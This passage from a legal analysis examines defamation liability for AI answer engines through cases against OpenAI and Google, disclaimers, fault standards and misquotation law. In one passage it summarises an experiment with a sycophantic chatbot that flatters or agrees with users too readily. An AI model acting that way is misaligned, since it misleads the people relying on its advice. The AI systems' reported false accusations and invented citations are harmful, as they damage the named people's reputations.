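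Calvert had made the same prediction before the ruling and worried that companies would lose a reason to reduce errors. Afterwards, in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Calvert welcomed the decision because it rewarded OpenAI for its efforts against hallucination as well as for its warnings. That fairly describes Cason's discussion of fault, but not the ground about meaning, on which a company could in principle win with warnings alone.

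The ruling comes from a county trial court and does not bind other judges. Walters told Clements (2025), in *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation*, that he lacked the resources for a long legal fight and had decided not to appeal, so no higher court has reviewed it.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case is much closer to the example of the doctor. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he went undercover in prison for the FBI to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. The courts later expunged Keene's conviction, and Apple TV turned his memoir into the series *Black Bird*.

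Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews made four false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. The judge's opinion, which Volokh excerpted at length in Reason, lists them. In answer to searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth", one Overview stated that he was serving life without parole for multiple convictions, another that he was serving life for murdering three women, and a third that he had a drug trafficking conviction. A search for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" produced the claim that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Google's system may have mixed him up with Hall, the man he informed on.

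All four Overviews cited and linked to a Wikipedia page, which contained none of the false statements. Keene's relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the first two. He complained to Google three times and says Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, the legal news service Mealey's (2026) reported in January. On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago allowed the claims over three of the four Overviews to continue. He dismissed the drug-trafficking claim, probably because what the Overview said was close to the truth.

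Durkin did not decide whether a disclaimer would have protected Google. Google said that every AI Overview carries a notice that AI Overviews "may include mistakes". Keene's complaint did not mention such a notice, his exhibits did not show one, and he said that his lawyer's test searches had produced Overviews without it. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Durkin analysed the Overviews as if they had carried no warning. Google had the same difficulty in Starbuck v. Google, where it relied on a disclaimer that the complaint never discussed, according to the opinion on the Delaware Courts website.

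A company that wants to rely on a warning therefore needs records showing that the user saw it with the disputed answer, and a plaintiff needs full screenshots. If Google can prove that the warning appeared, the parties will argue about its effect again at summary judgment or trial.

Durkin did reject two related arguments, and his reasons would still matter then. Google argued that users could easily have discovered the error by opening the Wikipedia link. Durkin found no support in Google's cases for the idea that a link to correct information cancels a false statement. He wrote that many ordinary users would not read the article without some reason to question the Overview. The Munich court had said much the same about links in May.

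Google also relied on Walters, but Durkin called the context "wholly distinct". Riehl had deliberately gone to a chatbot, asked it to produce a piece of work and received repeated signs that the result was unreliable. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact. Durkin quoted Google's description of search as a way to connect users with "relevant and reliable information", which is in tension with its argument that nobody would rely on the result.

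The opinion's discussion of citations is its most important part for misattribution. Google described AI Overviews as a "starting point" for users who want to "dig deeper". Durkin thought that a factual statement with a citation instead suggests that the Overview summarises verifiable facts from the source and that the user need not research further. On this view, a false citation makes it harder for the company to deny that it was stating a fact.

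Search and chatbots are harder to separate than the opinion suggests. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used could not search the web and gave no links. The current version can do both, and many people use it to look things up. Its answers with citations now resemble the Overviews about Keene more than the conversation in Walters. A court that followed Durkin's reasoning would probably pay more attention to how a company presents an answer than to whether it calls the product search or chat.

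Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, alleges that the errors continued for more than a year after his first complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The claim about a life sentence in Butner allegedly reappeared on 15 June 2026. Later Overviews allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", the latter on 27 September, thirteen days after Durkin's ruling. Keene says he never sold guns. The complaint gives two figures for damages, at least $2.5 million on its first page and what appears to be $250 million further on, without explaining the difference. When Bot Mutiny reported on the filing on 15 October, the court record showed no response from Google.

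Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a similar case with better evidence of harm. It alleges that a Google AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and cited sources that did not support the claim. Quinn Emanuel contrasts Riehl with the Overview's readers, who were members of the public with no inside knowledge, and some of whom cancelled contracts. The company seeks more than $100 million. Google would find it hard to argue that no reasonable person could have believed the Overview if Wolf River can produce customers who did.

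### Do people heed the warnings?

Judges don't usually commission a survey to decide what a reasonable reader would understand. Research on actual readers is still useful, because the argument for disclaimers assumes that disclaimers change how people read. The evidence so far suggests that they do so only a little.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner above the chat throughout, which disclosed that the system was an AI, warned that it was sycophantic, or gave that warning and described how the sycophancy could affect them. The plain AI label made no measurable difference to how people saw the system. The two sycophancy warnings reduced trust slightly, by no more than 0.18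 standard deviations, and had little influence on whether the chatbot's advice swayed people.

This experiment was about advice, so it does not directly show how people react to a false accusation attributed to a newspaper. But its warnings were more specific than "AI responses may include mistakes" and stayed on screen throughout, so a vaguer line in small print is unlikely to do better.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) examined disclaimers in three fields, one of which was AI content. Participants trusted AI content somewhat less than content in the other two fields, but their average trust rating for it was still above the midpoint of the scale, despite a warning that the information could be inaccurate or incomplete. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The study also found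 signs of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a warning they see every day.

*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) reviews the literature and describes the findings as mixed. It cites studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious and less reliant on AI, but also research on toxic content in which disclaimers often had little effect on experienced users. Although that research addressed a different problem, it fits badly with the idea that a standing notice best protects regular users. Riehl, an experienced user, seems to have learned caution mainly from catching ChatGPT's mistakes.

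As AI systems become more accurate, readers are more likely to believe their false answers despite a warning. When ChatGPT was new, the law professor Orin Kerr suggested that nobody who tried it could think its output was factually accurate. That is no longer plausible for systems that answer most questions about the day's news correctly. Volokh's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which says that hallucinations "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users come to trust the model. A reader who has received a hundred correct answers under the same warning has good reason to believe the next one.

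### Where the warning appears

The effect of a disclaimer should therefore depend on where it is and what it says. Suppose first that the only warning about the answer on the doctor is in the terms of service, which do not bind the doctor. The terms could still matter as context, as they did in Walters, but most users will not have read them. John Goldberg, a Harvard law professor who reviewed Volokh's full article for Jotwell, agrees that such a clause does not defeat liability if a reasonable reader would take the answer as factual.

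A warning under every answer is better, since the user can at least see it. But it appears under correct and incorrect answers alike, so it gives the user no reason to doubt the accusation against the doctor in particular. In this respect it is like the notice on the newspaper's front page. A court that followed Walters closely might give the warning real weight, especially if the user had caught the engine inventing things before, but most of the older case law suggests that it should not be decisive.

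A warning beside the doubtful sentence would do more. The engine might write, "A regulator may have fined this doctor, but we could not confirm it." Readers would be more careful with that, but under the rule on rumours it is still an accusation, and the doctor could lose patients over it. The company would be much safer if the engine wrote, "We found no record of any fine against this doctor," which makes no accusation. A precise warning may be useful mainly because the system has to check for a source before writing it, and can leave the claim out if it finds none.

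An AI answer might say, "According to the newspaper, the regulator fined the doctor", with a link, and underneath, "AI responses may include mistakes." The citation is likely to outweigh the general warning because it is specific and names an organisation that people trust, so readers may assume that journalists have checked the claim. They may well take the warning to mean that the AI could have misunderstood something, without suspecting that the newspaper never ran the story. Durkin's reasoning about citations supports the doctor here, although he did not have to weigh a citation against a visible warning.

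Even if a disclaimer doesn't remove an answer's defamatory meaning, it can still reduce the damages the doctor recovers. Goldberg expects prominent warnings to make judges and some juries sceptical about causation and damages, particularly when a plaintiff cannot identify anyone who saw and believed the answer. The doctor is in a stronger position because a specific user cancelled a contract. Goldberg gives a similar example in which an employer rejects a job applicant after an AI search returns a fabricated claim about them.

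Volokh also considered and rejected a new legal exception for information that everyone understands to be preliminary, similar to the protection for people who report suspected child abuse in good faith. Officials who receive such reports are supposed to investigate before they act, whereas people who read AI answers often act on them straight away.

### England, Australia and South Africa

No court in South Africa has decided an AI defamation case. BizCommunity's *Courts Confront Growing Wave Of AI-Driven Misinformation Claims* predicts that AI companies would do worse there than OpenAI did in Georgia, because disclaimers are not "magic wands" that cure defamatory speech. It also says that a company would probably have to prove it had not been negligent, which would lead a court to examine its systems closely.

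In 2023 Brian Hood, a mayor in the Australian state of Victoria, pursued a claim against OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had in fact been the whistleblower. The matter ended in early 2024 after OpenAI corrected the output, so no judge ruled on whether ChatGPT's warnings protected OpenAI from liability.

In English law, too, publishers can't escape liability by presenting a claim as a rumour, but one precedent could help AI companies. In Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995), a tabloid had put the faces of two soap opera actors on pornographic photographs, with an article explaining that the pictures were fakes. The actors lost. The House of Lords held that a court must read a publication as a whole, even if many readers would have looked only at the pictures and headlines. Google could argue that an Overview and the notice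 below it should also be read together. But the article in Charleston specifically said that the pictures were fake, whereas "may include mistakes" doesn't tell readers that the claim about the doctor is false.

Walters would probably have lost in England too, for a different reason. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must show that a statement caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing on the media law blog Inforrm, thinks this would be difficult when the only person who saw the statement did not believe it. English judges normally decide what words mean by asking how an ordinary reasonable reader would understand them, and treat what the actual reader believed as a question of harm. The claim could therefore have failed because of what Riehl privately knew, without any finding that the disclaimer changed the meaning of ChatGPT's words.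 Tedone also expects that finding to become harder to make as people come to trust AI and stop checking its answers.

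## What fault must a defamed person prove, and does a complaint change it?

An American plaintiff who shows that readers would take an answer as fact must still prove that the company was at fault. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person, such as the doctor, usually must prove only negligence. Judges developed both standards for publishers whose staff read what they print, but nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does. A complaint can change that by making someone at the company aware of the falsehood.

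### The standards for public and private figures

The actual malice standard comes from New York Times v. Sullivan (1964). L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over a civil rights advertisement that contained several factual errors, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict, reasoning that critics of officials will inevitably make some mistakes, and that many would stay silent if any mistake could ruin them.

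The Court later extended the rule to public figures and defined recklessness narrowly. Under St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), the plaintiff must show that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the statement, so a failure to investigate is not enough by itself. The plaintiff also needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. In mid-2026 the Court declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN, which opponents of the actual malice standard had hoped the Court would use to overturn it, as Masnick (2026) reported on the blog Techdirt.

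Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) covers private people. A magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record, and its managing editor had made no effort to check. The Supreme Court let each state choose its own standard for private plaintiffs, as long as the state requires some fault. The Court also held that private plaintiffs who don't prove actual malice can recover only for actual injury, not presumed damages (money for harm that the law assumes) or punitive damages. Actual injury includes humiliation and mental suffering as well as lost income, but the plaintiff has to produce evidence of it. Most states chose negligence, including California, as Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* explains.

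The limit on damages does not apply to purely private matters. In Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985), a credit-reporting agency had told five subscribers that a Vermont builder was bankrupt. A teenager whom the agency paid to read court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the builder's. The Supreme Court upheld $50,000 in presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without proof of actual malice. An answer engine that mixes up two small firms in a reply to one user makes a very similar mistake. But a court would probably treat faked data in a drug trial as a matter of public concern, so the doctor would likely have to prove actual losses, such as the cancelled contract.

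Most doctors are private figures, and a company cannot turn someone into a public figure by defaming them. But a doctor who campaigns publicly about drug trials might have to prove actual malice if the accusation is about that subject.

### Whose knowledge counts when nobody read the sentence?

AI companies can argue that hallucinations cannot involve actual malice because they are "not the result of human choice or agency", according to *Can AI Defame?*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The law has no settled way to attribute knowledge to a language model, so a plaintiff has to find a person who knew the statement was false.

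A plaintiff cannot prove that a company knew a statement was false just by showing that the company had information contradicting it. In Sullivan, the newspaper's own files contained articles that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this did not prove knowledge. The plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew it was false. In Keene v. Google, the cited Wikipedia page did not support the Overviews, but under the Sullivan rule that does not show that anyone at Google knew the Overviews were wrong.

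Knowing that a system sometimes hallucinates is not enough either. In the Walters ruling, which AEI quotes, Judge Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received "would probably be false". Similarly, a newspaper editor knows that some of next year's stories will contain errors, but not which ones. If 95% of an engine's answers are correct, its staff have good reason to expect any given answer to be correct.

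This reasoning is weaker when a company knows about a more specific failure. Suppose its own tests show that when the engine describes a fine that none of the pages it found mention, it has usually invented the fine. Staff who released the engine unchanged would know that most such answers were false, which looks much more like recklessness. No American court appears to have ruled on evidence like this.

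### Knowledge after a complaint

Suppose the doctor sends the company a screenshot of the answer and a letter from the regulator confirming that there was no fine. The staff who read the complaint now know that the accusation is false, but the company does nothing, and a week later the engine repeats the accusation to another user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) argues that a court might find actual malice in such a case, because the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's.

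Complaints can be more useful for proving fault against an answer engine than against a newspaper. A newspaper usually receives a complaint after it has printed the story, so the complaint reveals little about what its staff knew at the time. An answer engine writes a new answer for each user, so if it repeats the claim after a complaint, the company had already been warned.

The doctor would need to prove:

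- what the complaint said and what evidence of falsity came with it
- that it reached someone responsible for the engine's answers, who could have acted
- that the engine later made substantially the same accusation to someone other than the doctor.

The company holds most of this evidence, so a plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing it.

A company can reply that a complaint does not prove anything, since people also complain about true statements and publishers do not have to believe every denial. This objection is weaker in cases of misattribution, because staff can open the cited page and see whether the accusation is there. If it isn't, the only basis the engine gave for the accusation does not support it.

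The harder problem is that the engine's answers vary. A newspaper can delete an article, but an engine may have no stored sentence to delete, and it may produce a different accusation tomorrow. A company that knows the first accusation was false does not necessarily know that the second is false. It is also unclear whether a company acts with actual malice if it tries to correct the engine and fails. The doctor could respond that the company should have stopped the engine from answering questions about the doctor until the correction worked.

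### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a filmmaker and activist who has campaigned against diversity programmes at companies including Walmart and Harley-Davidson, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). His suit against Google depends heavily on complaints he made before the statements he is suing over. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court allowed the suit to proceed on 24 July 2026. The facts set out in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) are Starbuck's untested allegations.

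In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He complained in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into Gemini, and Starbuck posted another complaint. Two days later Sonnenberg told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received written complaints from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

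The suit covers 22 statements by Google's AI between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The AI said that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife (who does not exist), and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Four statements placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck says that the AI also invented sources for its claims. Google did not argue that any of the 22 statements was true. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a Google spokesperson had told reporters that most of the allegations concerned Bard hallucinations that Google addressed in 2023. However, all 22 statements are from 2025.

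Google argued that the complaint did not quote the letters and that the letters had gone to lawyers, not to the people who control the AI. Adams replied that Google had not produced the letters either. She thought it possible that they identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who then did nothing. Since both letters came before all 22 statements, they could have identified them only if the AI had made the same accusations earlier. That may be more likely for the repeated claim about the Capitol riot than for the claim about the shooting, which appeared two months after the second letter.

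Adams also did not rule out that lawyers could count as the responsible people. Courts have rarely considered who is responsible for a statement written by an AI, and she observed that managing such a tool is a team effort.

The allegedly invented sources also counted in Starbuck's favour, although neither side had discussed them in arguing about malice. Adams noted that courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice. But a human reporter who invents a source knows it is invented. If Google's model invented the sources, Starbuck would still have to show that someone at Google knew it was doing so.

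Google cited its disclaimers to argue both that no reasonable reader would believe the statements and that it had not acted with malice. Adams could not consider the disclaimers yet because Starbuck's complaint did not mention any and Google had not supplied one as an exhibit. She could not tell what they said, how prominent they were or whether people asking about Starbuck had seen them, and she refused Google's request to accept their contents without evidence.

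Better evidence might not be enough. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood. A warning about mistakes can suggest that a company is trying to be honest about its product's limits. But if the company knows a statement is false, the warning misleads readers by presenting it as possibly true.

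The evidence for deliberate engineering is very weak, however. It comes from the output of Google's chatbot, which allegedly included an admission of the bias and a statement that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about Starbuck. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that he describes as routinely lying. Volokh had called such admissions "red herrings". A chatbot can generate false statements about itself as easily as about Starbuck, and the opinion doesn't show that this one had access to Google's user records. Before any evidence was available, Adams nevertheless declined to rule out that the AI could examine its own programming and report on it accurately.

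She also relied on the user figure to infer that other people had seen the 22 statements. Starbuck has two other witnesses but has named neither. One is a woman whose mothers' group was discussing whether to support his causes when a member found the assault allegations. The other is a stranger who thought Starbuck had taken part in the riot. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying them would probably be a problem later.

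Starbuck is seeking $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, does not presume damages. Adams held that his alleged emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough for now under Tennessee law.

The decision means only that the case can continue. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is reasonably conceivable, while federal courts require it to be plausible. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), a recorded discussion for the Hoover Institution, covers what its programme notes call Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules". A federal judge might well have disregarded the chatbot's confessions. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of what particular people at Google knew. No later ruling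 appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Negligence in design

A private plaintiff can also argue that the company was negligent before anyone complained, because it released an engine that quotes and cites sources without a reasonable check that those sources contain what the engine attributes to them. Volokh has suggested that companies could check quotations this way.

To supply the evidence that Walters lacked, the doctor would need an expert to identify a specific check, show that it was available when the company released the engine, and estimate its cost and how many errors it would catch. The expert would also have to show that the check would have caught the false statement about the doctor.

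This is easiest for invented quotations and dead links. A simple program can search the cited page for the quoted words, and the short link-checking program that Rao and colleagues tested removed nearly all the dead links. Checking whether a page supports a paraphrase is harder. A company can use a second model to compare the two, but that model will also make mistakes and may block accurate sentences.

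The main objection is that this theory could become liability without fault, which Gertz forbids. Every language model makes errors, and after any error a plaintiff can think of one more check that would have prevented it. The objection succeeds against the claim that releasing a fallible system is careless in itself, which Cason rejected, but it is much less persuasive against a plaintiff who identifies an easy check that the company knew about and left out. Courts deciding negligence have always considered whether a precaution was worth the burden.

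A plaintiff may also have trouble if no company in the industry uses the check. In Walters, as Loeb & Loeb explain, the standard was what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience typical of the profession would do. OpenAI's expert testified that it led the AI industry in reducing errors, but a company can do more than its competitors and still do too little. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), which was not a defamation case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs did not carry them. If a court took the same approach to answer engines, common practice would be relevant evidence but not decisive.

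### Wolf River Electric

The solar company Wolf River Electric may be the best test of these theories so far. It appears to be a private figure, and it has evidence that it lost customers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the company's case "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones for these reasons.

According to Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the company's employees found on 2 September 2024 that Google's AI had falsely stated that the Minnesota attorney general was suing Wolf River over deceptive sales practices. The AI attributed this to "recent news reports" and cited four pages: a *Star Tribune* article, a customer review, a press release from the attorney general and a KROC News story. None of them reported such a lawsuit. The press release and the KROC story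 were about a lawsuit against other companies and never mentioned Wolf River.

A check for the company's name would therefore have flagged two of the four citations. The *Star Tribune* article and the review would have required a closer comparison, which is harder to automate. Google would probably respond that pages often support a claim without naming the company in full, and that a crude filter would remove accurate answers too. An expert could measure how often the filter would do so.

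Other searches produced different versions of the story, including one that dated the lawsuit to March 2024. Some versions included advice to contact the attorney general, and Wolf River says several customers filed complaints as a result.

The complaint describes four lost deals in March 2025. One customer cancelled a $39,680 contract after finding lawsuits when he "Googled" the company. Another refused a $26,400 proposal. A third cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had told them the claims were false. A non-profit then withdrew from projects worth about $174,000, citing "several lawsuits in the last year". The deals total about $390,000, although not every customer mentioned an AI answer.

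The company is seeking far more than that. The complaint asks for just "over $50,000" on each of three defamation counts because Minnesota's rules tell plaintiffs to state only that figure when they want a larger sum. A letter served with the complaint put the company's losses in 2024 at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 the company estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. To recover anything close to these amounts, it would have to show that the false claims, rather than bad reviews or a weaker solar market, caused a much wider fall in sales.

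Presumed damages could help close the gap, and the company claimed them in its letter. But in Maethner v. Someplace Safe (2019), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs must prove actual malice to get presumed damages when the statement concerns a public matter. An alleged lawsuit by the attorney general over consumer fraud probably counts as a public matter. So Wolf River can win on negligence alone, but it may need evidence of what Google knew to recover more than its proven losses.

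Wolf River's own lawsuit may supply some of that evidence. Google said it had "acted quickly to fix" the problem. But PPC Land reported that on 11 November 2025, eight months after Google received the complaint, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim about the attorney general. Wolf River would still have to show that the people responsible knew or seriously suspected that the correction had failed.

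There appears to have been no reported ruling on fault or damages in the case as of early December 2026. Google moved it from state to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state courts on 9 January 2026. Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving the case, which started in March 2025 with the letter claiming $24.7 million.

### What a disclaimer proves about fault

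A disclaimer can be evidence of care. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, presents the company's warnings to users as one reason Walters could not prove even negligence. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a commentary by the law firm Haynes Boone, Judge Cason also counted the warnings and OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination as evidence against actual malice.

A plaintiff can use the same warning as an admission that the company knew about the risk. In response to Starbuck's suit, a Google spokesperson quoted by the ABA Journal called hallucinations "a well-known issue" for all language models, and added that Google tells users about them and tries to reduce them. This does little to prove actual malice, since it shows only general knowledge of the risk. It is better evidence of negligence, because Google could hardly argue that it had not foreseen false statements.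 The parties would then dispute whether a warning was a sufficient precaution.

In product liability, a warning generally does not excuse a manufacturer from making a reasonably safe product when it could. The same principle should apply with more force to defamation, where the company warns one person and the harm falls on another. The doctor cannot avoid the damage by reading the notice. The notice helps the doctor only if it leads users to disbelieve the accusation, and research on warning labels suggests that few would. A company that warned of false citations but left out an easy check for them would be relying on users to protect the doctor.

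The wording and position of the notice also matter. Wolf River's complaint describes a notice that read "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." According to the complaint, users could see it only after clicking "Show more", and it did not warn them that the lawsuit they had just read about might not exist.

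## What if the engine misquotes a person or misreports a real document?

Answer engines sometimes find a real interview or court record and then misquote it. A person who sues over a misquotation may face the problem that the real words were nearly as bad, which does not arise when an engine invents a fine. American courts ask whether the new wording changed the meaning, a test that comes from a dispute over a magazine profile.

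### Masson v. New Yorker

The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives soon after a 1981 lecture on his theories about Freud. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him for *The New Yorker* and portrayed him largely through long quotations, which made him look arrogant and foolish. Masson sued for libel. None of the six passages that reached the Supreme Court matched his words on more than 40 hours of tape, although Malcolm said she had not recorded some of their conversations.

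In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that readers give quotations more weight because they take quotation marks to mean the words are the speaker's own, rather than a writer's interpretation. An invented quotation can harm someone by asserting a false fact, as when an official appears to admit to a criminal conviction, or simply by making the person look bad for having said it. Kennedy's example of the second harm was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made it up, Lennon might have had a defamation claim whether or not the remark was true. Kennedy added that people readily believe a confession, because few people incriminate themselves without good reason.

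The Court nevertheless refused to treat every altered quotation as false. Reporters tidy up grammar and reconstruct conversations from notes, and could hardly work if every changed word exposed them to a lawsuit. An alteration counts as a falsehood only if it causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". This applies libel law's older rule of substantial truth, under which small errors do not matter if the gist is right. The usual test is whether the published version would leave a reader with a different opinion than the truth would.

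The Court held that a jury could find a material change in five of the six passages. The exception was a quotation in which Masson said he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better". On tape he said that he "just liked it". In one of the other five, Masson appeared to say that senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo", but on tape he said only that he was "much too junior" for them to be seen with. In another, Malcolm shortened a colleague's plea for silence, leaving out the hint that Masson might get his job back. As a result, Masson seemed to be refusing to do "the honorable thing".

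The lower courts had held that Malcolm was excused if her version was a "rational interpretation" of what Masson said. The Supreme Court allows writers that freedom when they describe an ambiguous source in their own words, but not when they use quotation marks. Masson still lost. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless.

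### Three AI misquotations

A defamation claim over Perplexity's rewording of union leader Sharon Graham's remark about "savage pay cuts" would fail the Masson test, because the rewording kept her meaning and nobody would think less of her for either version.

This result is harder to justify for an answer engine than for a reporter. The Court was lenient because reporters turn speech into print, often from incomplete notes. An engine that quotes a web page already has the words in writing and could copy them. Justice Byron White, who dissented in part, made a similar point about Malcolm's tapes and added that a writer who is unsure of the exact words can leave out the quotation marks. But defamation law compensates people for damage to their reputation, so a court has nothing to compensate if an inexact quotation does no damage.

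Suppose the doctor told a newspaper, "I never gave patients the drug before the trial ended," and the engine drops the word "never". The change is plainly material, because the doctor now appears to admit to endangering patients.

An engine can also reverse someone's meaning without changing any of their words. Price v. Stossel (2010) concerned a television clip in which the preacher Frederick Price appeared to boast about his wealth. In the full sermon, he was speaking as a hypothetical character. The trial judge thought the clip was substantially true because Price was rich. As LexPlug's *Price v. Stossel* explains, a federal appeals court held that the judge should have compared the clip with the sermon, not with Price's actual wealth. A program that searches the cited page for the quoted words would miss this kind of error because the words are there.

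The doctor's case is strongest if the engine invents a confession. If it writes that the doctor told the newspaper "I changed the data because the trial was failing", and the doctor gave no such interview, there is no original statement whose gist the engine could have preserved. The doctor would still have to prove fault. In Masson, the Court counted it against Malcolm that she could have checked the quotations, because she had the tapes and no tight deadline. An answer engine also has the source text available as it writes, but that is better evidence of negligence than of actual malice.

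Kennedy also wrote that readers may have reason not to take a work's quotations literally if it admits that it is historical fiction or that it recreates conversations from memory. "AI responses may include mistakes" is much less specific, and readers who see it will probably still assume that quotation marks enclose a speaker's exact words. Printing "quotations may be paraphrased" beside each answer might excuse a clumsy rewording, but it wouldn't help with the invented confession, because readers would still think the person had confessed.

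### Accurate and garbled summaries of official records

To answer questions about people, an engine often uses court records and government press releases, many of which contain accusations that may be untrue. The fair report privilege, an exception to the usual rule on repeating accusations, lets the public learn what courts and agencies are doing. A newspaper that accurately reports a fraud lawsuit against a doctor is not liable even if the doctor is innocent.

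New York's version, reproduced in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Civil Rights Law*, protects any "person, firm or corporation" that publishes "a fair and true report" of an official proceeding. It is not limited to journalists, so an AI company could rely on it. Even if Section 230 does not cover paraphrases, the company would have a good defence for a faithful summary of a court record.

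Judges do not require reports to be perfectly accurate. A federal appeals court has described the test as whether a "rough-and-ready summary" is substantially correct, according to the law firm Brooks Pierce's commentary *New Jersey Court Narrows Fair Report Privilege*. In Alf v. Buffalo News, a case about coverage of a company's plea agreement, New York's highest court held that judges should not examine a report with "a lexicographer's precision" (New York Appellate Digest, 2013). In another New York decision in the Digest, the court applied the fair report privilege to reports based on a Justice Department press release and noted that a publisher need not give the plaintiff's side.

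A summary loses the privilege if it gets the substance wrong, for example by reporting an allegation as a finding or a civil penalty as a criminal conviction. New York's statute also excludes any libel in "other matter added" by the publisher, a description that fits hallucinated text. If an engine summarises nine paragraphs of a judgment correctly and invents a tenth, the privilege does not protect the tenth. A disclaimer warning of possible errors cannot restore the privilege, because it depends on whether the report matches the record.

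### The Grybniak suits

Two suits filed by Sergii Grybniak test how much an engine can simplify a legal record. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Grybniak and his company, Opporty, over a sale of crypto tokens that had raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors. The SEC's *Sergii “Sergey” Grybniak and Opporty International, Inc* (2025) summarises the outcome. In September 2024 a federal court found that the two had sold unregistered securities. The SEC had also accused them of fraud, but the court left that for trial because the facts were in dispute. No trial took place, and in February 2025 Grybniak accepted a final judgment with a $100,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations.

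Grybniak later sued Google and X over their AI products' output about the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) quotes some of it. One answer stated that he was "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations and engaging in deceptive conduct", and attributed this to federal court rulings. An answer from Grok stated that, according to the SEC and a federal court ruling, he had "committed securities fraud and related violations". Grybniak says the errors continued after he reported them.

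Eugene Volokh counts these as the eighth and ninth such suits in American courts, and notes that they differ from most of the others. Both answers allegedly overstated what real documents said, which is a common complaint against newspapers. Neither invented the case or confused Grybniak with someone else. Volokh thinks Grok was right that the SEC believed Grybniak had committed fraud, but apparently wrong about the court.

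The first answer closely follows the SEC's description of its complaint, in which it accused Grybniak of "making material misrepresentations and omissions and engaging in other deceptive conduct". The AI seems to have kept the accusation but dropped the word "alleged". That makes a large difference to most readers, because anyone can make an allegation, but a court hears both sides before it rules.

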